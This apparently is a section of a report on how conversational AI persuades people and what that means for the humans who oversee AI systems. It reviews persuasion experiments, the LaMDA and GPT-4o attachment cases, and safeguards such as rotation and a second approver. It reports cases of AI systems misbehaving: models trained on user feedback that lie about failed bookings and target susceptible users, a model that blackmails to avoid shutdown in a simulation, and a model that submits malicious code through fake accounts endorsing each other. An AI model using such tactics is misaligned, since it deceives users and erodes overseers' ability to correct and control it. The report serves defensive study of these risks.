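The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), involved 76,977 people in Britain. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers had 19 models argue for positions on 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid. Talking to a model moved opinions 41 to 52 percent more than reading a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 percent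 of a conversation's effect remained.

The researchers varied the size of the models, their training, their instructions and what they knew about each participant.

| Change to the AI | Extra shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (openly available models) | 2.3 |
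| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Tailoring to the individual | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, were about the same size and differed in their later training, so a developer can make a model noticeably more persuasive without making it bigger. The draft-picking method raised one small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o's.

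Facts worked better than any other tactic the researchers tried. Models that appealed to the participant's moral values, or asked questions and listened sympathetically, did worse than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across 91,000 conversations, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. David Rand, who co-wrote the study, argued more generally in Temple Law's *bots facts and persuasion* (2025) that facts and evidence are the best way to change minds durably when people are paying attention. If he is right, facts may sway an attentive overseer more than an inattentive voter.

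Tailoring had a small effect in the experiment, but the models knew at most a participant's starting opinion, the reasons for it, and nine details such as age and party. An AI that has worked with an overseer for a year could know which arguments she has accepted before and which colleagues she trusts, so tailoring might have a larger effect on her.

More persuasive models were also less accurate. Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate, but when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, only 62 percent of its claims were, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, since a model told to make up information made more of them and was no more convincing. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims, so a system could misinform an overseer without trying to deceive her. A long justification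 full of factual claims is therefore poor evidence that a request is safe.

### Newer models against advertisements and professionals

Chen and colleagues then tested newer models in two experiments, with 19,145 people and seven models in total. In the first experiment, the models outperformed campaign advertisements on immigration and the minimum wage. The minimum wage comparison relies on an earlier study because a technical fault replaced the video advertisement with a blank page. The models also had more time to make their case. A typical chat contained more than 600 words from the AI, far more than a speaker can fit into a 30- to 60-second video.

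Chen and colleagues found that telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 to use evidence raised its persuasive effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points, but the same instruction cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0. Without the instruction, GPT-5 often urged people to do something, such as sign a petition. Opinions shifted more in conversations with more of this advice, but not in those with more numbers and named sources. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, and a model may suggest a petition mainly to people who are already changing their minds. Still, overseers who learned to distrust only heavy use of statistics might miss a model that persuades in another way.

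A fair comparison between AI and human persuaders needs humans who are good at persuasion and want to win. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited several kinds of skilled persuaders and offered prizes of up to £1,000 to the best. The study covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

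| Persuader | Shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Forty-three of them returned for the coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching did not make them significantly more persuasive. None of the 275 individual persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

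The AI's main advantage was speed. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. An AI company could similarly limit a system's messages to the people who approve its requests, but the system would still be as persuasive as a champion debater.

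Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

The last experiment measured what people did as well as what they thought. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

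Most of this influence faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. When participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on how much they gave. Waiting before answering a request therefore gives an overseer some protection, but less if the AI can make its case again before she answers.

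### An adviser who gives wrong answers

An overseer who works with one system for months has many chances to learn whether its advice is good. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) studied a short version of this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Throughout the quiz, a persuader chatted with them and argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, chosen at random. The persuader was either a person, who earned money for success, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

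People who took the quiz alone got 70 percent right. This rose to 82 percent when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55 percent when it argued for the wrong one. With human persuaders, the scores were 78 and 62 percent. Claude therefore outdid the human persuaders by 4 points when arguing for right answers and by 7 when arguing for wrong ones, although most quiz takers still rejected its wrong answers.

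On the first question, people followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than a human's, but the gap narrowed by about 1 point with each further question. Almost all of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Some quiz takers remained at least 80 percent sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it. They followed its advice 73 percent of the time before this happened and 60 percent afterwards. The same experience with a human persuader made no difference, and human persuaders' influence did not fade over the ten questions.

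The quiz suggests that people lose trust in an adviser they have caught giving wrong answers, but it is no reason to think they grow resistant to one who seems reliable. About half of Claude's advice was wrong by design, so people had many chances to catch it. On questions where Claude argued for the right answer, its influence did not decline significantly. An AI that was cultivating an overseer could give good advice for months and mislead her once, so the quiz does not show that overseers will grow resistant to an AI with time.

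The analysis of fading was also exploratory, and ten questions in one sitting gave participants little chance to form a relationship with the AI. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 was no more persuasive than humans overall, though its influence faded in a similar way.

None of the larger 2026 experiments repeated the test, but the finding that people rarely notice falsehoods in political arguments suggests that its result has a limit. Someone who knows the answer to a quiz question can tell that the adviser is wrong, but few people know the correct figure in a debate about housing. Overseers make both kinds of decision, and they are more likely to learn that a system is unreliable if someone checks its claims against the logs and tells them the result.

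### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

The longest experiment ended in autumn 2026. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built an assistant resembling ChatGPT and paid American voters to use it. For the first four weeks it behaved normally, and people's trust in it rose slightly. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of the voters to groups. In one group, the assistant began to argue covertly against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It raised the subject only when it fitted the conversation, and at most once per session. Another group kept the normal assistant for eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

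Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the single open argument moved them by 0.49 points. The estimated equivalents in a yes-or-no vote on a monthly payment of $1,500 are shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points.

The quiet approach failed partly because the assistant seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, but 40 percent still never saw a mention. The lack of chances wasn't the only reason, because people whose usual topics gave the assistant more of them were no more persuaded. The remarks were also brief, at about 54 words in a typical conversation that contained them, compared with 212 in the open argument. Even so, users in this group rated the assistant as slightly more biased than others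 did and were less willing to keep using it.

The experiment is good evidence that a familiar assistant cannot easily shift people's politics with occasional asides, but it is weaker evidence about overseers. Basic income came up in about 3 percent of conversations, whereas an overseer's daily work is to judge the AI itself, including whether its output is reliable and how much access it should have. The assistant in the experiment also didn't do favours for people or gradually build up to a request.

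In an earlier part of the same study, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which presented a favourable view to half of them and a balanced view to the other half. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), about half the effect of the open argument over basic income. Three weeks later, the effect had shrunk to 0.10 standard deviations.

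How much repeated contact matters depends on whether such effects add up. Suppose each conversation moves an overseer's opinion by *d* points, and a fraction *r* of the accumulated shift survives until the next conversation. After many conversations, the total levels off at

*d* / (1 − *r*).

With *d* = 10 and *r* = 0.4, close to what the 2025 British study found after a month, the effect of monthly conversations would level off at about 17 points. With weekly conversations and the same steady rate of fading, *r* would be about 0.8 and the total would approach 50 points. Both totals assume that the twentieth conversation is as persuasive as the first, which is doubtful, because opinions get closer to the end of the scale and people may become warier. Velez and colleagues surveyed participants every week and found no clear build-up, but their assistant's effect was so small that one would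 have been hard to detect.

*Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset of more than 30,000 conversational turns between AI and 770 Italian adults, who took part in four rounds and reported after each session how far the AI had persuaded them. The participants were members of the public with no decision to defend, so a similar record of overseers at work would be more useful.

### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

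Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of professionals who were trying to check an AI's work. Researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group employees, who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Many of them questioned the model's suggestions, asked for its reasoning or pointed out inconsistencies.

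The model usually defended its first answer, more intensely the harder the consultants pushed. It began by adding statistics that supported the original conclusion. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to take more care, but kept the conclusion. When challenged further, it used a wider mix of arguments, appeals to its own credibility and attempts at rapport. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, it also gave users large amounts of unrequested data and analysis. The British experiments suggest why that could persuade users, since the models there were most persuasive when they packed a conversation with claims.

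No other experiment comes as close to the situation of an overseer who asks a model to account for itself. But it did not test whether challenging the model makes it more persuasive, because the consultants chose when to object. They may have pushed hardest when the answer was weakest or when they had already been arguing for a while. Walsh also doesn't report how many consultants gave in. The wider study included more consultants, 244 according to Stackpole (2026) in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*.

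Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, objected that the model dated from 2023 and that the task may have had no correct answer. Both points are fair. Later models may respond differently to criticism, and if several brands were reasonable choices, the model was not at fault for standing by one, as a business student might when questioned by a sceptical professor. The study still shows a weakness in checking a system by questioning it, because every question gives the system another turn to argue.

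The researchers advise people to verify facts outside the chat, and organisations to have a separate AI criticise the first one's answers. Similarly, an overseer who sees a suspicious log entry could first compare it with records the model did not write, and then ask the model about it. A second AI would help less if it came from the same model and shared its faults.

### From an opinion to a breach of duty

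Apart from the charity experiment and the quiz, these studies mostly measured opinions. An overseer whose opinion of an AI improves slightly may still make the same decisions. Suppose she approves a request only if she is at least 90 percent sure that it is safe. An argument that raises her confidence by 10 percentage points would change her decision if she started at 85 percent, but not if she started at 50. Persuasion of the strength found in these experiments would therefore matter mainly in borderline cases, but an AI that chooses what to request and when can present her with many of them.

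The donation of up to £1 is the closest example of people doing what the AI was pushing for, but the donors had no duty to refuse. An overseer who breaks a rule may lose her job, and she can usually ask a colleague first. But she may spend hundreds of hours with the system, while participants typically spent 10 to 15 minutes with an unfamiliar partner. None of these experiments measured the attachment some people form to chatbots in daily use, or gave the AI anything to offer in return for help.

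Hackenburg and colleagues also coached the persuaders, not the online volunteers they were persuading, so the study doesn't show whether training would help overseers resist persuasion. Knowledge of an issue seems to help only a little. The AI beat human persuaders by 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about an issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. An expert overseer may be harder to mislead about her own field, but that is a guess, since researchers have not run a comparable experiment on trained AI reviewers over weeks or months.

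It is also unclear whether knowing that the other party is an AI makes people more careful. Researchers at Stanford's business school found that participants were more open to opposing political views when they believed an AI had made the argument, because they thought it was more objective (Stanford, 2025).

### Warnings and training

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some participants a one-paragraph warning before they talked to an AI about politics. They warned that such systems can sound confident when they are wrong, may have been instructed to persuade, and may present only one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the AI's influence by about 48 percent, or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Adding which side the AI would take made no further detectable difference.

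The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally. This is encouraging, because overseers need to keep using these systems and believing them when they are right. However, participants read the warning just before a single conversation, and an overseer who sees it every morning may stop reading it. Overseers also already know that the AI might be trying to influence them, and knowing this did not stop some gatekeepers from losing the AI box game.

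The effects of practice might last longer than those of a notice. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) argues that people should experience an AI's failures for themselves, drawing on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961. In this theory, exposure to a weak version of a misleading argument prepares people to resist a stronger one, as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. A 2010 review of experiments found that the protection can extend to arguments the training did not cover. In one field experiment, about 5.4 million YouTube users saw 90-second videos that demonstrated common tricks, such as scapegoating and false choices.

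The case for using this with AI is still mostly theoretical. The YouTube videos dealt with crude tricks, whereas the models in these experiments persuaded people largely with relevant factual claims, some of them false. The quiz offers more direct support, because people followed Claude's advice less often after they had seen through one of its wrong arguments. Training could give overseers that experience. Denise Prell's case at Clinton showed that a cautionary tale is not a substitute for it.

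An AI company could test such training by giving it to a random half of its new overseers. Some weeks later, a model could try to persuade all of them to approve a request they should refuse, in a setting where approval has no real effect. The company would then compare how many overseers in each group approved the request, rather than ask for their opinions. It could repeat the test after six months to see whether the training's effect had worn off.

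## What deployed AI systems have done to the people who use and test them

Most participants in the persuasion experiments spent a few minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot, discussing something they weren't responsible for. Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, talked for months to a system he was assigned to test. He came to believe it was a person, and he lost his job after campaigning on its behalf.

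### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In autumn 2021 Lemoine began checking whether LaMDA, Google's unreleased system for building chatbots, produced discriminatory or hateful language. *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022) reports that during a conversation about religion, Lemoine noticed LaMDA writing about its rights and personhood and decided to ask more. In another exchange he objected to one of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which he thought made robots into slaves. LaMDA asked whether a butler was a slave. When Lemoine replied that a butler gets paid, LaMDA answered that it needed no money because it was an AI. He said this apparent awareness of its own needs "led me down the rabbit hole".

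On March 28 and 30, 2022, Lemoine and a colleague held nine conversations with LaMDA about whether it was sentient, meaning able to have feelings and experiences. They edited these into a single interview, and in April Lemoine sent it to senior executives under the title *Is LaMDA Sentient?* Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president, and Jen Gennai, who ran the Responsible Innovation team, looked into his claims and rejected them.

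Lemoine also invited a lawyer to his home to talk to LaMDA, and told a representative of a congressional committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google. On June 6 the company put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. Before he lost access to his account, he emailed a list of 200 colleagues, calling LaMDA "a sweet kid" and asking them to take good care of it in his absence, but nobody replied.

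In July 2022, Google dismissed the researcher who had claimed that its LaMDA AI was sentient. It called his claims "wholly unfounded" but said it dismissed him for persistently breaking its employment and data security policies (CNN, 2022). The company told reporters that LaMDA had been through 11 separate reviews, according to Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*. Google also said that LaMDA tended to go along with leading questions.

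Lemoine disputed parts of this story. He told an interviewer that he had not hired the lawyer himself, but had found one at LaMDA's request, and that LaMDA had then retained him (Lodewick, 2022, *Google’s suspended AI engineer corrects the record*). In TechTarget's *Ex-Google engineer Blake Lemoine discusses sentient AI*, he described LaMDA's sentience as a working hypothesis. He had wanted Google to replace its standard AI tests with methods from psychology and cognitive science. When Futurism interviewed him later, he still believed that some AI systems were sentient.

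### Whether LaMDA won him over

Lemoine's belief does not prove that anything manipulated him. There is no agreed test for sentience, and he acknowledged in his memo that it could not settle the question. He took his concerns to managers before going to a newspaper. He also says that when he asked Gennai what evidence would convince her, she answered that nothing would, because programs can't be sentient. If he remembers this correctly, the memo could not have changed her mind.

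The interview was weak evidence that LaMDA was sentient. Early on, Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. Later he said the conversation was meant to convince more engineers that it was a person. A system that follows its user's lead would have agreed whether or not it felt anything. When Tiku asked LaMDA if it ever thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine explained that it had told her what she wanted to hear because she had treated it like a robot, but that would also explain the answers it gave him.

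He knew about this danger, but knowing did not protect him from it. During the interview he raised the possibility that he was projecting human qualities onto the system, and pointed out that it sometimes described doing things it could not have done, such as being in a classroom.

The rough test for capture needs a colleague with no history with the system, and Margaret Mitchell, a former head of Google's Ethical AI team, comes close. She admired Lemoine and used to introduce him to newcomers as "Google's conscience", but when she read a shortened version of his memo, she saw a computer program. The colleague who interviewed LaMDA with Lemoine agreed with him, and so did not act as a check on his judgment. According to Lemoine, this colleague thought there was more going on inside simpler chatbots than he did. The colleague may have held that view all along, so it is unclear whether LaMDA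 influenced both of them.

The memo also linked to the complete transcripts and gave the hours at which the conversations would appear in Google's logs, so anyone with access could see exactly what LaMDA had written. Logs can expose an overseer who lies about a system, but Lemoine was not lying. The two sides disagreed about what LaMDA's words meant.

Lemoine's beliefs changed how he worked. He promised LaMDA he would do everything he could to make sure others treated it well. After it said it wanted developers to ask for its consent before experimenting on it, he asked every time. It always agreed, though it hesitated once over a test of whether emotional manipulation could make it break its restrictions. Lemoine ran the test and reported that it could, a useful finding for the developers. But if LaMDA had refused, his rule would have let the system block a test of its own safety. A company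 may decide to take an AI's stated wishes into account, but it should set that policy openly rather than leave it to each tester.

Lemoine never gave LaMDA wider access to Google's systems, and there is no sign that he could have. Someone who shared his beliefs about LaMDA and could approve its requests would have posed a greater risk.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Ordinary users have also tried to protect a particular model. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes an angry Reddit post, which received 10,000 upvotes, from a user who said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and had felt human. Within days, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman announced that the older model would return and remarked on how attached some people were to specific models.

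On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI said it had earlier restored the model because some paying users preferred it and needed more time to move their work. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reported that by the time of the announcement only 0.1 percent of users chose GPT-4o on any given day, which is still 100,000 people for every 100 million users. PiunikaWeb (2026) described plans for street protests at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) called the retirement a "calculated breach of trust".

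*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the campaign. About 27 percent expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Both figures include the 6 percent that did both, so about two thirds of the posts did neither.

Practical dependence and emotional attachment often went together. Of the 192 posts that described practical dependence, 48 percent also expressed emotional attachment, compared with 24 percent of the others. Relying on a model may make people fond of it, or fondness may lead them to use it for more of their work. People who post in a protest campaign are unlikely to be typical users. Still, an overseer who depends on a model for her results may be more likely to care about it, so the two routes to capture should not be treated as independent risks.

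Many users were angry with OpenAI. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,400 posts by main theme. About 15 percent were about people's experiences with GPT-4o, a similar share were about OpenAI's conduct and whether users could trust the company, and another 11 percent were about organising the campaign.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety problem. This happened with GPT-4o, and the model did not need to plan it. Users liked its manner, which The Decoder describes as people-pleasing, and they put pressure on OpenAI. The model stayed available to paying users for about six months longer than the company had first intended.

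OpenAI brought back a product its customers wanted, many of them for ordinary reasons, which is not capture. But if its staff had been trying to withdraw GPT-4o because of a serious safety fault, they would have faced the same pressure, including from people who didn't know about the fault.

### Companionship, dependence and loneliness

Some emotional use of AI is now common, at least among young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third of them had used AI as a companion, and 68 percent had asked it for advice. About 93 percent had at least one strong friendship in person, so most of those who had used AI as a companion also had such a friendship. In most countries, these users were more likely to rate their relationship with the AI as middling than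 as good or bad. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), 27 percent of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social involvement with AI.

Such conversations are nevertheless a small part of what people do with general-purpose assistants. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, cite research on ChatGPT in which only 1.9 percent of messages discussed relationships or personal reflection. The figures are compatible if many people use AI this way occasionally and a few do so a lot. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content in more than 3 million conversations. A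 company that measured only its overseers' average attachment to an AI could miss the one or two who were strongly attached.

In the Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than others. The researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led them to AI, AI had made them lonelier, or something else explained both. Moving to a new city, for example, may leave a teenager lonely and with more time to spend with a chatbot.

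In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it for longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

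The researchers did assign conversation topics at random. Some people discussed a set personal topic each day, some an impersonal one, such as how historical events had shaped technology, and the rest could choose. Heavy users given impersonal topics were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot than heavy users who could choose. The difference was small, and participants used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day on average. Even so, an AI company should not assume that talking to a system only about work protects its overseers from dependence.

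Zhao and colleagues produced better evidence about cause by blocking 625 regular ChatGPT users from more than 30 AI assistants. Of these users, 84 percent used ChatGPT most often for productivity. About half, chosen at random, lost access for two weeks, and the rest lost it for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. With a difference of that size, a random person from the two-week group would be less lonely than a random person from the one-day group about 53 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Two weeks after the experiment, the gap was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a further survey.

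AI use therefore seems to have made these adults slightly lonelier. The experiment did not test AI companions, and lonely people turning to AI could still explain most of the pattern in the Gallup survey. Participants also knew which group they were in, and all of them had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which a deeply attached user might have refused.

For overseers, the change in social contact may matter more than the change in loneliness. The two-week group met more people in person, and some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI. An overseer who takes most of her questions to a model talks less to her colleagues, who then have fewer chances to notice that her judgement is changing.

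Regular contact with an AI does not always create a habit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

### Influence that nobody asked for

Some AI systems do try to influence people without instructions from the user. The same paper describes an audit of six popular companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation when users said goodbye, for example by making them feel guilty about leaving. These tactics kept people talking for longer and served the companies' commercial interests, so they are not evidence that an AI was pursuing its own goal.

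Training can produce similar behaviour even when nobody intends it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn approval from users simulated by other AI models. The model behaved almost entirely well at first, but within a few rounds of training it had learned to win approval in harmful ways. In one setting, it responded to a failed booking tool by telling users that their booking had gone through or trying to talk them out of the trip. In another, it learned to encourage users who wanted support for a harmful habit.

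At first every simulated user rewarded this behaviour. The researchers then made only some users susceptible, describing them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up just 2 percent of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

This would be hard to catch by sampling. If an auditor checked how such a system behaved with 20 randomly chosen users, there would be about a 67 percent chance (0.98²⁰) that none of them belonged to the susceptible 2 percent. With 100 users, the chance would still be 13 percent. A colleague's good experience with a system is therefore weak evidence of how it behaves with another overseer. Anyone checking on an overseer should read that overseer's conversations with the system instead of starting a new one.

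The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried helped only partly. Adding ordinary safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could have falsely reassured a developer. Using another AI to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, but the model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

The experiment used artificial users and a model far weaker than those of 2026, and the descriptions of susceptible users made their susceptibility more obvious than real people usually would. It shows that this kind of targeting can arise from training, but not how often it does in commercial products. It also suggests that AI companies should avoid training a model on its overseers' approvals, because that would reward the model for finding out which overseers approve most easily and what persuades them.

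In 2025, Anthropic ran simulations to test what models would do when someone threatened to shut them down. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces the company's account. In one scenario, an executive at a fictional company was having an affair and planned to shut down Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The model threatened to reveal the affair to his wife and superiors. Models from every major developer that Anthropic tested showed some willingness to commit harmful acts such as blackmail or corporate espionage. At the time, Anthropic knew of no case in which a model had done this in real use.

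The experimenters wrote both the threat and the secret into the story, so the results can't show how often a model would have such an opportunity or take it. Blackmail also differs from cultivation because the victim knows at once that the system is acting against him. It works on someone who fears exposure more than the consequences of giving in, as Smith did when he kept quiet about Leung. An overseer is harder to blackmail if she can report an embarrassing secret without losing her job, or if the system cannot read her private messages.

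### Attachment without a plan, and how it would come to light

The KGB officer who met Lonetree wanted secrets from him, and an investigator who discovered this would have understood the relationship. No such purpose has emerged in the cases of LaMDA or GPT-4o. An investigator who searched their conversations for a scheme might have found only agreeable answers and concluded that there was nothing to worry about. So a company cannot wait to act until it has proof that an AI is manipulating someone. It can watch for behavior by the overseer, such as promising to protect the system, showing it to an outsider or letting it decide which tests to allow.

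Lemoine's case came to light because he told executives, 200 colleagues and a national newspaper about it. An overseer who began to approve a few more requests, or to read the logs less carefully, would not make the news, and might not realise that she had changed. If her employer noticed, it could move her to other work without telling anyone. An inspector general and several courts eventually exposed the details about Smith and Connolly, but an AI company would not normally have to answer to either for reassigning an overseer.

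Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA, and that it knew of nobody else who had made such sweeping claims. This suggests a rate below 1 percent, but that figure counts only people who spoke out. Lemoine's collaborator shared his view, and Lemoine left that person's name out of the published interview. A person can also react strongly to a system without being won over by it. Agüera y Arcas wrote that he had "felt the ground shift under my feet" when he talked to LaMDA, but he rejected Lemoine's conclusions.

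Lemoine was also one of the first people to talk at length with such a fluent system. Overseers in 2026 are used to fluent chatbots, so they are probably less likely to mistake fluency for a mind. However, they also depend far more on these systems for their work, and an overseer won over through dependence would attract much less attention than Lemoine did. If ten overseers had been won over and each case had a 10 percent chance of becoming public, there would be about a 35 percent chance that the public had heard of none of them.

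## Which countermeasures would work for the overseers of an AI

Measures designed for handling informants and prisoners need some changes before they can protect people who oversee an AI. Lemoine had a colleague with him when he interviewed LaMDA, but the colleague agreed with him. A limit of two or three years on his posting would have come too late, since he reached his conclusion within months.

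### How an AI differs from an informant or a prisoner

Leung took years to form relationships with two FBI agents in different cities, whereas one AI model can deal with every overseer in a company on the same morning. This weakens both rotation and dual handling, because they depend on finding an overseer the model has not already influenced, and there may be none left. But the company can compare what the model told different overseers about the same request. The FBI had less chance to do that with Leung because Smith often met her alone.

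A model that stores notes on past conversations may also keep them when staff change. A new overseer then inherits a system with a record of how her predecessor made decisions, and perhaps of what she herself told it on an earlier project. An informant remembers such things too, but a company can clear a model's memory. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest having a weaker, trusted AI delete personal details about employees from the notes. The trusted AI would sometimes delete things the model needs for its work, so frequent clearing would make the model less useful, and nobody has measured how often would be best. Even after clearing, the overseer still remembers the conversations, and the model keeps the same manner, which was what many GPT-4o users were attached to.

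A company's biggest advantage is that it can record everything an overseer and a model say to each other on its own systems. The FBI, by contrast, had no record of what Smith and Leung said to each other in the United Kingdom. The company's logs would not cover an overseer's private account with the same model, so the company would also need a rule against discussing work on private accounts.

The biggest disadvantage is that an AI can offer useful work instead of money. Connolly's spending on a flashy boat worried even Bulger. But an overseer who lets a model write her analysis has nothing to hide, because her employer pays for the model and wants her to use it. An investigator would find no suspicious payment and would have difficulty telling a personal favour from ordinary help.

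A company can also test a model in a way no agency could test a source, by running copies through a mock approval process hundreds of times and seeing what they tell the people who decide. Dassanayake and colleagues point out that some current models can tell a test from real use, so the results may be too reassuring.

### Rotation

Agencies rotate staff mainly to stop attachments from forming, but no study has tested whether rotation does this. The strongest evidence for rotation concerns dependence. Hertzberg and colleagues found that Argentine loan officers stopped hiding bad news about their borrowers when a successor was due. In Abbink's experiment on private gain, randomly re-matching players cut corrupt decisions by about two thirds, although the players were anonymous and never spoke.

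In practice, managers have undermined time limits by granting exceptions. When the FBI gave reasons for keeping an agent on a source beyond five years, it generally cited trust, rapport and productivity, which tend to grow with time. The bureau also changed Smith's supervisors repeatedly while leaving him in place.

Moving an overseer to another project may not separate her from the AI, just as moving Sweat out of Clinton's tailor shop left Mitchell in contact with Matt. To break the contact, a company has to move her to a different model or to work that involves no oversight, and if it has one leading model, it may have few such jobs.

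Rotation also reduces expertise, and it can make people careless just before they leave, as seems to have happened at the Indian bank. Approvals that expire when the approver leaves would limit the damage.

It is worth rotating out overseers who have vouched for a model's safety, preferably on a date they can't predict. There is moderate evidence that people find it harder to protect their past judgements when a successor takes over. It is much less certain that rotation prevents overseers from becoming attached to the model. Rotation will do little if the successor also needs the model to succeed.

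### A second person

Involving a second person in a decision has helped in some experiments and done harm in others. In Schikora's experiment, pairs of officials were more corrupt than lone officials, and in Horten's, pairs lost much of their independence after a short chat. But in an experiment by Alysandratos and colleagues, a monitor who had no vote and no share of any bribe deterred some investors from offering one. So the benefit seems to depend on whether the second person has a stake in the outcome and can decide independently.

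Organisations have often failed to maintain checks on handlers. The FBI excused Smith from bringing a witness to payments, and in Boston the supervisors who were supposed to check on Connolly joined his dinners with Bulger.

An AI adds a problem that neither case had. If both approvers ask the model to summarise its own request, both have heard only the model's account. The model may even supply the second opinion itself, through a fake account. In July 2026, during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model submitted the code from one invented account and endorsed it from another. People noticed and the attempt failed. An approval should therefore count only if it comes through a login that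 the model can't use, from an employee whose identity the company has confirmed.

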